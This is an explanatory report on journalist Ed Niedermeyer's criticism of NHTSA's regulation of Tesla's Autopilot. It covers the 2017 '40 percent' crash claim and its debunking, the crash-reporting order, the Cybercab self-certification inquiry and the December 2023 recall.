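# Ed Niedermeyer on US regulation of Tesla's Autopilot and automated driving

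## Who Niedermeyer is and how US car safety regulation works

Edward Niedermeyer is an American journalist who covers the car industry, especially Tesla. Since 2016 he has argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and can require recalls, was too slow, too trusting and too secretive in overseeing Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He attributes some of this to the agency's limits, saying in The War on Cars' *Tesla is a Fraud with Ed Niedermeyer*, a podcast interview, that the regulator is "not set up to understand and handle these problems". The law is at least partly responsible, because it gives NHTSA very little say over a new car until people are already driving it.

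### His work and the dispute of 2016

Niedermeyer left college in 2008, and the only work he could find was writing blog posts for $25 each for The Truth About Cars, a website his father had written for. He tells this story in *One Company, One Beat*, a set of interviews that the Columbia Journalism Review published in June 2026. He became the site's editor-in-chief and covered the collapse and bailout of General Motors and Chrysler. He was later a senior editor at The Drive, another car site, and joined the trade paper Automotive News in 2018. He published *Ludicrous*, a history of Tesla, in 2019, and co-hosts The Autonocast, a podcast about automated vehicles.

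In 2025 Niedermeyer had a second book on the way, *The Autopilot Effect*, about the competition between Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo. It was probably renamed *Elon Take the Wheel*, which came out on 1 December 2026, the day he discussed it on a Left Anchor podcast episode of the same name. According to the summary from its publisher, BenBella Books, it covers how regulators, financial markets and the media failed to confront the risks of Tesla's technology.

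Between the two books he was communications director of Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of more than 60 companies and organisations, according to a speaker's biography, FAV Summit's *Ed Niedermeyer*. Electronic Design's *Automakers, Tech Companies Unite to Spread the Word About Self-Driving* (2019) lists General Motors, Toyota and Waymo among PAVE's founding members. He therefore once spoke for a group that included a direct rival of Tesla, though his quarrel with Tesla began before he took the job.

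Niedermeyer's scrutiny of Tesla began with battery swapping. California gave carmakers almost twice as many clean-car credits for vehicles that could recharge quickly, and swapping a flat battery for a full one counted. Over a holiday weekend in May 2015, Niedermeyer spent four days at Tesla's swap station between Los Angeles and San Francisco. He saw long queues for the ordinary chargers and extra chargers that Tesla was running off diesel generators, but no battery swaps. He concluded that the swap scheme existed to earn credits. The rules required carmakers only to demonstrate that swapping was possible, with no check that customers ever did it. He later made a similar complaint about NHTSA, that it took companies' word for things it could have checked itself.

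In June 2016 Niedermeyer turned to federal safety regulation in a report on the blog Daily Kanban (2016). The front suspension of a 2013 Tesla Model S had come apart at about 70,000 miles, after the warranty had expired. Tesla offered to pay half of the $3,100 repair if the owner signed a "Goodwill Agreement". The owner had to keep the payment, the terms and the incident confidential, give up all related claims, and promise not to "voluntarily aid" any legal proceeding against Tesla over it. The passage Niedermeyer published made no exception for reports to NHTSA. He called this a potential assault on owners' right to report defects, and argued that it threatened the agency's only source of defect reports that carmakers do not control. "Only" may be too strong, but the law firm Butzel's *NHTSA, Confidentiality Agreements, and the Current Regulatory Environment* also describes NHTSA as relying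 extensively on information from consumers.

Some of his evidence was weak. He had two further examples, one from an owners' forum and one from a consumer complaint that alleged a $150,000 penalty for talking. He conceded that his larger charge of a cover-up rested on "a lot of 'ifs'". NHTSA's response supported him more than his own evidence did. A spokesman told Daily Kanban that the agency had learned of the "troublesome nondisclosure agreement" a month earlier and had told Tesla that any language discouraging owners from contacting the agency was unacceptable.

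Tesla called the accusation "preposterous". Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's position that the agreement did not mention NHTSA and had nothing to do with stopping anyone from talking to the government. The company said it only wanted to keep customers from using a good deed against it in court. It then published a blog post that named Niedermeyer and accused him of fabricating the issue. The post, which the interviewer quotes in Current Affairs' *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla*, raised the possibility that he had "something financial to gain" from a fall in Tesla's share price. Autoextremist's *Issue 1294* reproduced a statement in which Niedermeyer declared that he had never owned, and did not plan to own, Tesla shares or any derivative that would gain from swings in their price.

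NHTSA found no defect in the suspension and was satisfied with the changes Tesla made to the agreement, according to Digital Trends, which cites Reuters. Niedermeyer was therefore right to object to the agreement's wording, but his fear about the cars proved unfounded. There is no proof that the agreement ever silenced anyone, and the owner in his main example wrote that the incident had reached NHTSA. Niedermeyer's memory of the episode has since shifted. In 2026 he told CJR that Tesla had attacked him over the battery-swap story, but Tesla's 2016 post responded to the suspension report and, as Green Car Reports noted at the time, also brought up some of his earlier work.

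### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and most of the argument about Tesla concerns the line between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road at all times. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, and is usually called an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human while it stays inside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car would go anywhere a human could drive. The levels are a poor guide to how well a car drives. A Level 2 car may complete a whole commute without a mistake, but it is still Level 2 because a person has to watch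 in case it makes one.

Autopilot is Tesla's original Level 2 package. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, came later and also works on city streets, but despite its name it is still Level 2.

Niedermeyer thinks this arrangement is dangerous because the person in the driver's seat stops paying attention. His main evidence is a Google system, also called AutoPilot, which the company tested on its own staff in 2012. In his telling, they ate, put on make-up and got out their laptops, however often Google warned them. Google gave up on the product and aimed for Level 4 instead. Tesla, which had been discussing selling itself to Google at about that time, later launched its own Autopilot. Niedermeyer infers that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive,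 must have known what Google had found, but this is a guess, and the case against the design doesn't depend on it.

Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that two of Tesla's choices made things worse. Citing the Wall Street Journal, he said some employees wanted good driver monitoring, meaning sensors and alerts that check whether the driver is paying attention, but Musk refused because of the cost. Tesla also let owners use Autopilot on any road, although it had designed the system for limited-access highways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigated several deaths in which, he says, both choices played a part. Tesla ignored the NTSB's recommendations, which it could do because the agency investigates crashes but cannot regulate.

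Niedermeyer told The War on Cars that automated driving would be among the most important technologies of the century. The version he found plausible was a fleet of Level 4 vehicles with expensive sensors, working in a limited area. Tesla was promising a car that anyone could buy and that would drive itself anywhere using only cheap cameras, and he called that promise fraudulent.

Tesla has since moved some way towards operating a fleet. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service there with a small number of Cybercabs, purpose-built taxis with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The Cybercab cannot be a Level 2 product, because a supervising driver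 would have no controls to take over with. So by late 2026 Tesla offers driver assistance to private owners and also runs automated taxis, two businesses that the law treats rather differently.

### From safety standards to recalls

NHTSA's binding rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, set out how vehicles and their equipment must perform, with separate standards for brakes, lighting, mirrors and other equipment. Before a car goes on sale, its maker certifies that it meets every standard that applies to it. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) describes this system of self-certification, in which the agency writes the requirements and checks compliance later. Unlike European authorities, NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, but it can buy cars once they are on the market and test whether they comply.

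No federal safety standard sets requirements for a system that steers a car along its lane while a human watches, or for the driver monitoring that ought to go with it. Tesla must certify the steering wheel, pedals, mirrors and lamps of a car with Autosteer, as any other maker would, but not the software that steers it. Tesla could therefore sell Autopilot without first showing NHTSA that drivers would keep their eyes on the road.

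The agency's remaining power is over defects. A manufacturer must recall vehicles that fail a standard, and also those with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the faulty part. NHTSA can act on driver assistance only through this power, and it has to build each case from evidence.

The evidence usually comes from owners' complaints, crash reports or the makers' own filings, which staff first review informally. NHTSA's review of the Model S suspension went no further than this in 2016, when the agency's head said it was in "data collection mode" in an interview carried by Fortune (2016). If the pattern looks serious, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the maker for data and judges whether a safety defect may exist. It can then close the case or begin an engineering analysis, a longer stage in which investigators run tests,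 study individual crashes and work out how many vehicles share the problem.

When NHTSA's staff conclude that there is a safety defect, they can ask the manufacturer for a recall. Manufacturers usually agree, and the recall is then recorded as voluntary. If one refuses, NHTSA can make a formal finding and order the recall, and it may have to defend that order in court. The manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy, which for a driver-assistance system may be a software update. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation of it, called a recall query. Autopilot went through the two investigative stages before its December 2023 recall.

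The cars stay on the road throughout, and NHTSA depends on others for most of its information about them. Unsurprisingly, much of Niedermeyer's criticism concerns information, from the goodwill agreements of 2016 to the agency's 2017 claim that Autosteer had cut crashes by 40 percent.

### The Cybercab and Zoox

NHTSA's investigation of the Cybercab, on which Niedermeyer is not known to have commented, shows that a company can start a commercial taxi service on the basis of its own certification. The agency opened the investigation on 3 September 2026, the same day the taxis went into commercial service. The investigation is an audit query, which examines how a company met its legal duties and does not presuppose a faulty part. NHTSA's opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000. Tesla had told the agency that the cars complied with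 all applicable standards. NHTSA wants to see the process and technical data behind that statement, and in particular how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards were "inapplicable". Tesla did not have to stop the service when the query opened.

Tesla holds that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). Its argument might be that a rule about what a driver must be able to see in a mirror does not clearly apply to a car without a driver.

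Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, which is a different legal route from getting an exemption, though DaSilva uses the word "exempt" for what Tesla claims. A company that certifies its car declares that the car meets every applicable standard. A company that petitions for an exemption asks NHTSA for permission to deploy, for a limited period, a car that does not meet one or more of them. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox petitioned, and NHTSA approved the petition in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), which is hostile to Tesla, confuses the two routes by presenting self-certification as a way of getting an exemption.

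The same article quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA who now teaches environmental law at UCLA. She thinks the Zoox case made it clear that the agency expects makers of driverless vehicles to seek exemptions, and she called Tesla's decision to ignore this "gobsmacking". Her remark is good evidence of how the move looks from inside the agency, but it does not settle the legal question, because Tesla needs no exemption if the standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

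NHTSA's other work is, if anything, evidence against Tesla's reading. In June 2026 the agency issued a proposal on brake pedals, and Xinhua lists brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors among the subjects of eight rulemakings begun over the past year. The existing standards stay in force until that work is finished. If NHTSA believed its brake-pedal rule already did not apply to cars without drivers, it would have less reason to rewrite the rule, although it may only want to remove any doubt.

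## Crash data, from the 40 percent claim of 2017 to the reporting order of 2021

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, driving on Autopilot, hit a truck and trailer crossing the highway. Neither Brown nor the car braked. NHTSA opened an investigation that June and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. Its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), contained a sentence that Tesla would use for years: "the Tesla vehicles crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

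Musk tweeted the sentence the same day. Tesla cited the figure again in March 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Niedermeyer (2019) wrote in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* that NHTSA had dismissed the public's concerns about Autopilot with this one finding. That may fairly describe the finding's effect on the public, but the agency closed the case for other reasons, and the conclusion of its report does not include the crash rate. The agency reasoned that automatic emergency braking of that generation could not handle crossing traffic, that Autopilot required an attentive driver, and that Tesla had taken driver misuse into account.

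### How NHTSA arrived at 40 percent

Tesla gave NHTSA data on 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from 2014 to 2016, all with Autopilot. Some owners had driven for months before Tesla added Autosteer through a software update, which it began sending out in October 2015. Others bought cars that already had Autosteer. NHTSA added up the miles driven and the crashes that set off an airbag for the whole group, separately for the time before and after Autosteer was installed.

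NHTSA's spreadsheet shows 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, or 1.33 per million miles. It shows 192 deployments in 235.9 million miles afterward, or 0.81 per million, which is 39 percent lower. The agency published only a chart of the two rates, without the counts or mileage, so outsiders could not check the calculation. According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The calculation therefore compared cars that had Autosteer with cars that did not have it yet, and could not show how often airbags deployed while Autosteer was steering.

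Niedermeyer objected in March 2017, before outsiders had the data. In an article for Daily Kanban, he pointed out that Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking in March 2015, about seven months before Autosteer. He quoted a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, which found that a collision warning combined with automatic braking reduced rear-end striking crashes by 39 percent and those with injuries by 42 percent. He thought automatic braking was far more likely than Autosteer to have caused the 40 percent reduction NHTSA reported.

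Niedermeyer found a real flaw, but the match between the two figures is mostly a coincidence. The IIHS counted only crashes in which the equipped car rear-ended another vehicle. Airbags also go off when a car hits a tree or is hit from the side by another vehicle. If these rear-end crashes made up half of all airbag crashes, a 40 percent cut in them would reduce the total by only 20 percent. Some of the miles "before Autosteer" also came after March 2015, when the cars already had automatic braking. The braking could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

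He suggested that NHTSA left out the IIHS research either because it did not know of it, which would be "deep incompetence", or because it wanted to go easy on Tesla. The first explanation is wrong, because NHTSA cited the IIHS's 40 percent figure earlier in the same report and stressed that it applied to rear-end crashes. But this does not show that NHTSA deliberately hid the figure's relevance, since the agency may not have thought of it when it compared the crash rates.

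NHTSA backed away from the finding in May 2018, after Tesla had again credited the agency with it. Insurance Journal carried a statement in which NHTSA called its work a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further. The comparison makes sense as a rough screening test, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2017 report, which stated flatly that crash rates had fallen.

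### The lawsuit and the missing miles

Randy Whitfield, who runs a small data-analysis company in Maryland called Quality Control Systems, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency promised an answer by mid-April but did not send one. He sued in June, and in July NHTSA told him it had refused the request because disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After an adverse court opinion, the government changed its position and released the spreadsheet on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request. *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits*, a news report by Wolfe, treats the case as part of a pattern of poor defences by the agency.

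Whitfield published his analysis in February 2019 as Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, and Niedermeyer reported it for The Drive. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. When the two readings are equal, the mileage at installation is known exactly, but for many cars they differ, or one or both are missing.

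| What the data contain | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Million miles before | Airbag deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
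| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The third row contains the worst error. These 14,260 cars had 15 airbag crashes before Autosteer, so they must have been driven, but NHTSA counted no miles for that period because it did not know how many there were. Including the three crashes in the fourth row, 18 of the 86 deployments "before Autosteer" have no corresponding miles. Removing just those 18 lowers the earlier rate from 1.33 to 1.05 per million miles and shrinks the fall after Autosteer from 39 percent to 22 percent.

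Owners of the 8,881 cars in the second row drove some 59 million miles between the two readings, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted before installation, and the agency assigned these miles to neither period. Leaving them out lowers both mileage totals, but it distorts the earlier one far more because that total was so small. If half the missing miles belonged to each period, the cars in the first two rows together would have had 0.72 deployments per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 after it, so the improvement would vanish. The even split is arbitrary, since the true division is unknown, but it shows how much NHTSA's result depended on leaving these miles out.

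Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage. Their airbag deployment rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Whitfield also ran a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds of a crash, and found that the odds of an airbag deployment were about 2.4 times as high after installation. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.57 to 3.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

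This does not prove that Autosteer is dangerous. The group is 13 percent of the cars, and nothing suggests that it is a random sample. It leaves out cars that were wrecked beyond repair before Tesla installed Autosteer but can include cars wrecked afterwards, which would make Autosteer look worse than it is. The regression also gave the strange result that cars driven further were less likely to crash. Whitfield suggested that crashed cars may have been off the road for repairs or that the data may be inaccurate, and he declined to vouch for the data. Like NHTSA's figures, his include driving with Autosteer switched off.

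Quality Control Systems Corp. noted that NHTSA had asked only about cars with Autopilot, although Tesla had sold the same models without it, and those would have made a natural comparison group. Insurance records suggested a smaller benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, but no statistically significant difference in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

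Niedermeyer called the 40 percent claim "definitively debunked" but told readers that the small sample was "hardly" definitive. Both judgements are sound, because the data cannot support either NHTSA's claim or the opposite one.

In a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Tesla replied that Whitfield had "dismissed" all but 5,714 cars, and that his analysis covered about 0.5 percent of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. Whitfield answered that he had put all the data online and had accounted for all 43,781 cars. He was right about that, since most of his report deals with the cars that lack complete mileage. The growth of Tesla's fleet since 2016 is also irrelevant, because NHTSA's claim concerned these cars and these miles.

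Tesla also argued that its newer figures showed fewer accidents with Autopilot in use. For the last quarter of 2018, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without it, according to Claims Journal. But Tesla designed Autosteer for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without Autopilot, so much of the difference may be due to the type of road.

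### Incompetence or collusion

In a 2019 article, Niedermeyer asked whether NHTSA had merely been incompetent or whether the agency, or some of its staff, had "actually colluded with Tesla to present misleading data about Autopilot safety". He left the question open and offered no direct evidence of collusion. His circumstantial case was that NHTSA had published a figure favorable to Tesla and then fought to keep the data secret, and that it should have known about Tesla's habit of publishing bad statistics.

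The spreadsheet's errors look more like haste than deception. Treating unknown mileage as zero favoured Tesla because so many of the unknown miles came before installation, but that could have happened without intent. Other errors did not help Tesla. For 11 cars the agency subtracted miles from the "after" total, which made Tesla look very slightly worse, and one sheet of the workbook lists 86 earlier deployments where another lists 84. NHTSA also retreated publicly in May 2018, while the lawsuit was still running, which would be odd if it had been party to a deception.

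Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, gave Claims Journal a more ordinary explanation. He saw no scandal, just "an agency that's overworked, overwhelmed" and a rough calculation that took on more significance than anyone had intended. His account is the more likely one on the evidence so far, but it does not excuse NHTSA for letting the sentence stand for more than 15 months while Tesla relied on it. Smith had been more critical of Tesla. He said in Stanford CIS's *Tesla Keeps Using Disputed Crash Stat to Defend Autopilot* that a figure even close to 40 percent would be "one of the biggest safety advances since the seat belt", and that the company ought to supply the analysis and caveats if it kept using it.

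### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA stopped relying on occasional requests and ordered companies to report individual crashes. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) rests on a provision of the vehicle safety law that lets the agency require anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. The older early-warning reports were of little use for driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers filed them only quarterly and included a death only if someone had already blamed a defect. The reports also did not identify which cars had driver assistance or automated driving.

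The order applies to the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, developers of automated driving systems and operators of automated fleets, but not private owners or drivers. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met a threshold for severity. For Level 2 driver assistance, that threshold is now a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The threshold is lower for automated driving systems because no human is driving. A company that breaks the order risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

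The deadlines used to be shorter. Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the August 2021 version, which gave companies one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. NHTSA amended the order again in 2023 and in April 2025, and the 2025 version took effect on 16 June.

| Crash | Rule just before June 2025 | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
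| Death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user hit | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment, none of the above | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Car towed away, none of the above, automated driving | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Car towed away, none of the above, Level 2 | Report in five days | No report |
| Any other crash, automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report, unless damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated car |

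NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff ready on weekends and holidays, although the agency often took several days to follow up, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. This seems reasonable. Dropping Level 2 crashes that were reported only because a car was towed is a bigger loss, since a crash can disable a car without setting off an airbag. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected to the carve-outs and to the lack of any real answer to under-reporting.

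The order was still in force in May 2026, when NHTSA decided to keep it in its existing form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated 26 May, the agency asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years and said that it planned to turn the order into a regulation. The previous three-year approval dated from March 2023, and nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from that office. One commenter wanted Level 2 systems removed from the order, but NHTSA refused, saying that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

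### What the crash counts leave out

The mileage dispute Niedermeyer covered in his 2019 article also illustrates the main weakness of the order issued two years later. NHTSA had the wrong mileage in 2017, and it gets none under the order because companies do not have to disclose how far their vehicles drive or how many they have on the road. A company with 100 reported crashes may therefore have a better record than one with ten. In *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, its page about the order, NHTSA warns against comparing companies by their totals. It treats the reports as an early warning of possible defects, so a single crash can be enough to start an inquiry.

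The totals also depend on how much a manufacturer knows about its cars' crashes. Some cars send data to their maker almost immediately after a crash. Others send little or nothing, and the company may hear of the crash from a customer weeks later, or not at all. Tesla has complained that the order makes it look worse than its rivals for this reason, and NHTSA concedes that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. A high count for Tesla therefore does not show whether Autopilot is worse than its competitors.

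The duty to report begins when a company has "notice" of a crash, which means information from any source, verified or not. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, submitted in May 2026, proposed reducing the imbalance by also requiring companies that can receive data from their cars to look for crashes in it. Its example was Ford, which collected data on its BlueCruise driver-assistance system but had not designed the collection to detect crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

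NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from any source and in any form. That doesn't really answer the objection, because a broad definition doesn't help if the company never collects the information. Requiring companies to seek it out would also partly answer Tesla's complaint, though comparisons would still need mileage data.

The public sees less of these reports than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to withhold three parts as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Consumer Reports accepted that some technical details might be trade secrets, but argued that the account of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be one. The narrative is often the only part from which an outsider could work out how the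 crash happened.

Tesla has fought to keep such details private. After The Washington Post sued NHTSA for them in 2024, Tesla asked the court to reject the case, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well its hardware and software work, as The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reported. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records a separate inquiry into compliance with the order, opened in August 2025. Tesla again asked for confidentiality, this time for its answers to the agency, including its account of how it identifies and investigates incidents on the road.

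In 2019 Niedermeyer had demanded to know why NHTSA cared more about competitive harm to Tesla than about openness to the public. Part of the answer, as the Post's case shows, is that the law protects some of this information. In a ruling reported in April 2026, a federal judge in Washington found that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would harm the company competitively, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge did not accept that NHTSA had shown the same for the operational design domain. That field could help test Niedermeyer's complaint that Tesla let owners use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

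## The Autopilot investigation and the recall of December 2023

NHTSA closed the Brown case in January 2017 and did not open another defect investigation into Autopilot for four and a half years. It began a preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier incidents. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary of the case, dates the start of the engineering analysis to 8 June 2022.

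NHTSA staff took their findings to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. Eight weeks later, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles across every model that had any version of Autopilot.

### How much of the delay was avoidable

| Date | Event | Full months since Brown's death |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2016 | Joshua Brown dies in Florida | 0 |
| June 2016 | NHTSA opens its first Autopilot investigation | 1 |
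| 19 January 2017 | NHTSA closes it without finding a defect | 8 |
| 13 August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation | 63 |
| 8 June 2022 | Engineering analysis | 73 |
| 16 October 2023 | First meeting with Tesla about the findings | 89 |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files the recall | 91 |

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015 (AP, 2023), so drivers had used it for eight years before the recall. In the 91 months between Brown's death and the recall, NHTSA spent about seven months on its first investigation and 28 on the one that led to the recall. Niedermeyer's charge of slowness is strongest for the almost 55 months between the two investigations, when NHTSA had no open defect investigation of Autopilot.

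The agency has a partial excuse, because a small fleet produces few crashes to study. Tesla's data for the first case covered 43,781 cars with Autopilot, compared with two million by 2023. But NHTSA could have started collecting crash reports sooner. More than half of the crashes it eventually reviewed came from the Standing General Order, which it issued under a legal power it already had in 2017.

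A later crash also makes the 2017 decision look worse. In July 2023 a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as Brown's car had done seven years earlier. In 2017 NHTSA accepted that Tesla had taken misuse into account. After the Warrenton crash, it considered whether an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it, a question it could also have asked about Brown. It concluded that an attentive driver could have, and it counted the crash as evidence that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive.

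The investigation's 28-month length is easier to defend. Investigators reviewed video, data logs and event recorders from 446 crashes, questioned other manufacturers about their systems, tested rival cars and brought in specialists on how people use machines. NHTSA would have needed that evidence if Tesla had refused a recall.

The need for the investigation's final year is more doubtful. NHTSA added 510 crashes to its review from August 2022 to August 2023 and drew similar conclusions from them. Four were fatal crashes of a kind it was already investigating. NHTSA could perhaps have approached Tesla earlier, although the vehicle tests may have delayed it more than the crash reviews did.

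### What NHTSA found

NHTSA published its analysis in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* on 25 April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set 489 aside and kept 467, which make up the first three groups in this table.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
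| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

Of the 29 fatal crashes, NHTSA identified "at least 13" in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role. Those crashes killed 14 people. The true number of such crashes could be higher, because NHTSA had too little data to judge four other fatal crashes.

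All 13 were frontal crashes, in which Autopilot failed to respond to something ahead and the driver didn't react in time, so the car often hit it at high speed. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

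In the accidental cancellations, a driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the adaptive cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering it, and the driver might not notice until it left the lane. NHTSA calls this mode confusion. In 43 of the 55 such crashes it studied in detail, the impact came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

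The most damaging finding for Tesla was that drivers crashed while meeting its requirements for attentiveness. Tesla could have put more of the blame on them if they had ignored its warnings, but NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" after comparing Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which gave the driver a reason not to steer. The other systems let the driver steer, paused lane-centering and resumed it afterwards. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other makers preferred words such as "assist" or "team".

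Tesla's Autopilot did a great deal of the driving, was easy to switch on and monitored the driver only weakly. NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Other carmakers' systems did less of the driving or supervised the driver more closely.

NHTSA did not calculate a crash rate this time. It explained that Tesla's cars mostly report only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes police record. A damaged antenna or poor mobile signal can also prevent a report. This caution was welcome after the 40 percent claim, but it means the investigation could not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Drivers using no driver assistance also brake too late, and NHTSA gave no comparable figures for them. The comparison with other makers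 and the crashes of drivers who had passed Tesla's checks are stronger evidence for its case.

### What the software update changed

Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Mode confusion | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With it on, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
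| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and badly placed | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

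After the recall, drivers could still use Autopilot away from the highways it was designed for. Tesla added no hardware, so cars without a cabin camera remained without one. None of the recall's five parts dealt directly with loss of grip, which accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes. The recall also didn't change the Autopilot name or the way Autosteer resisted the driver's steering.

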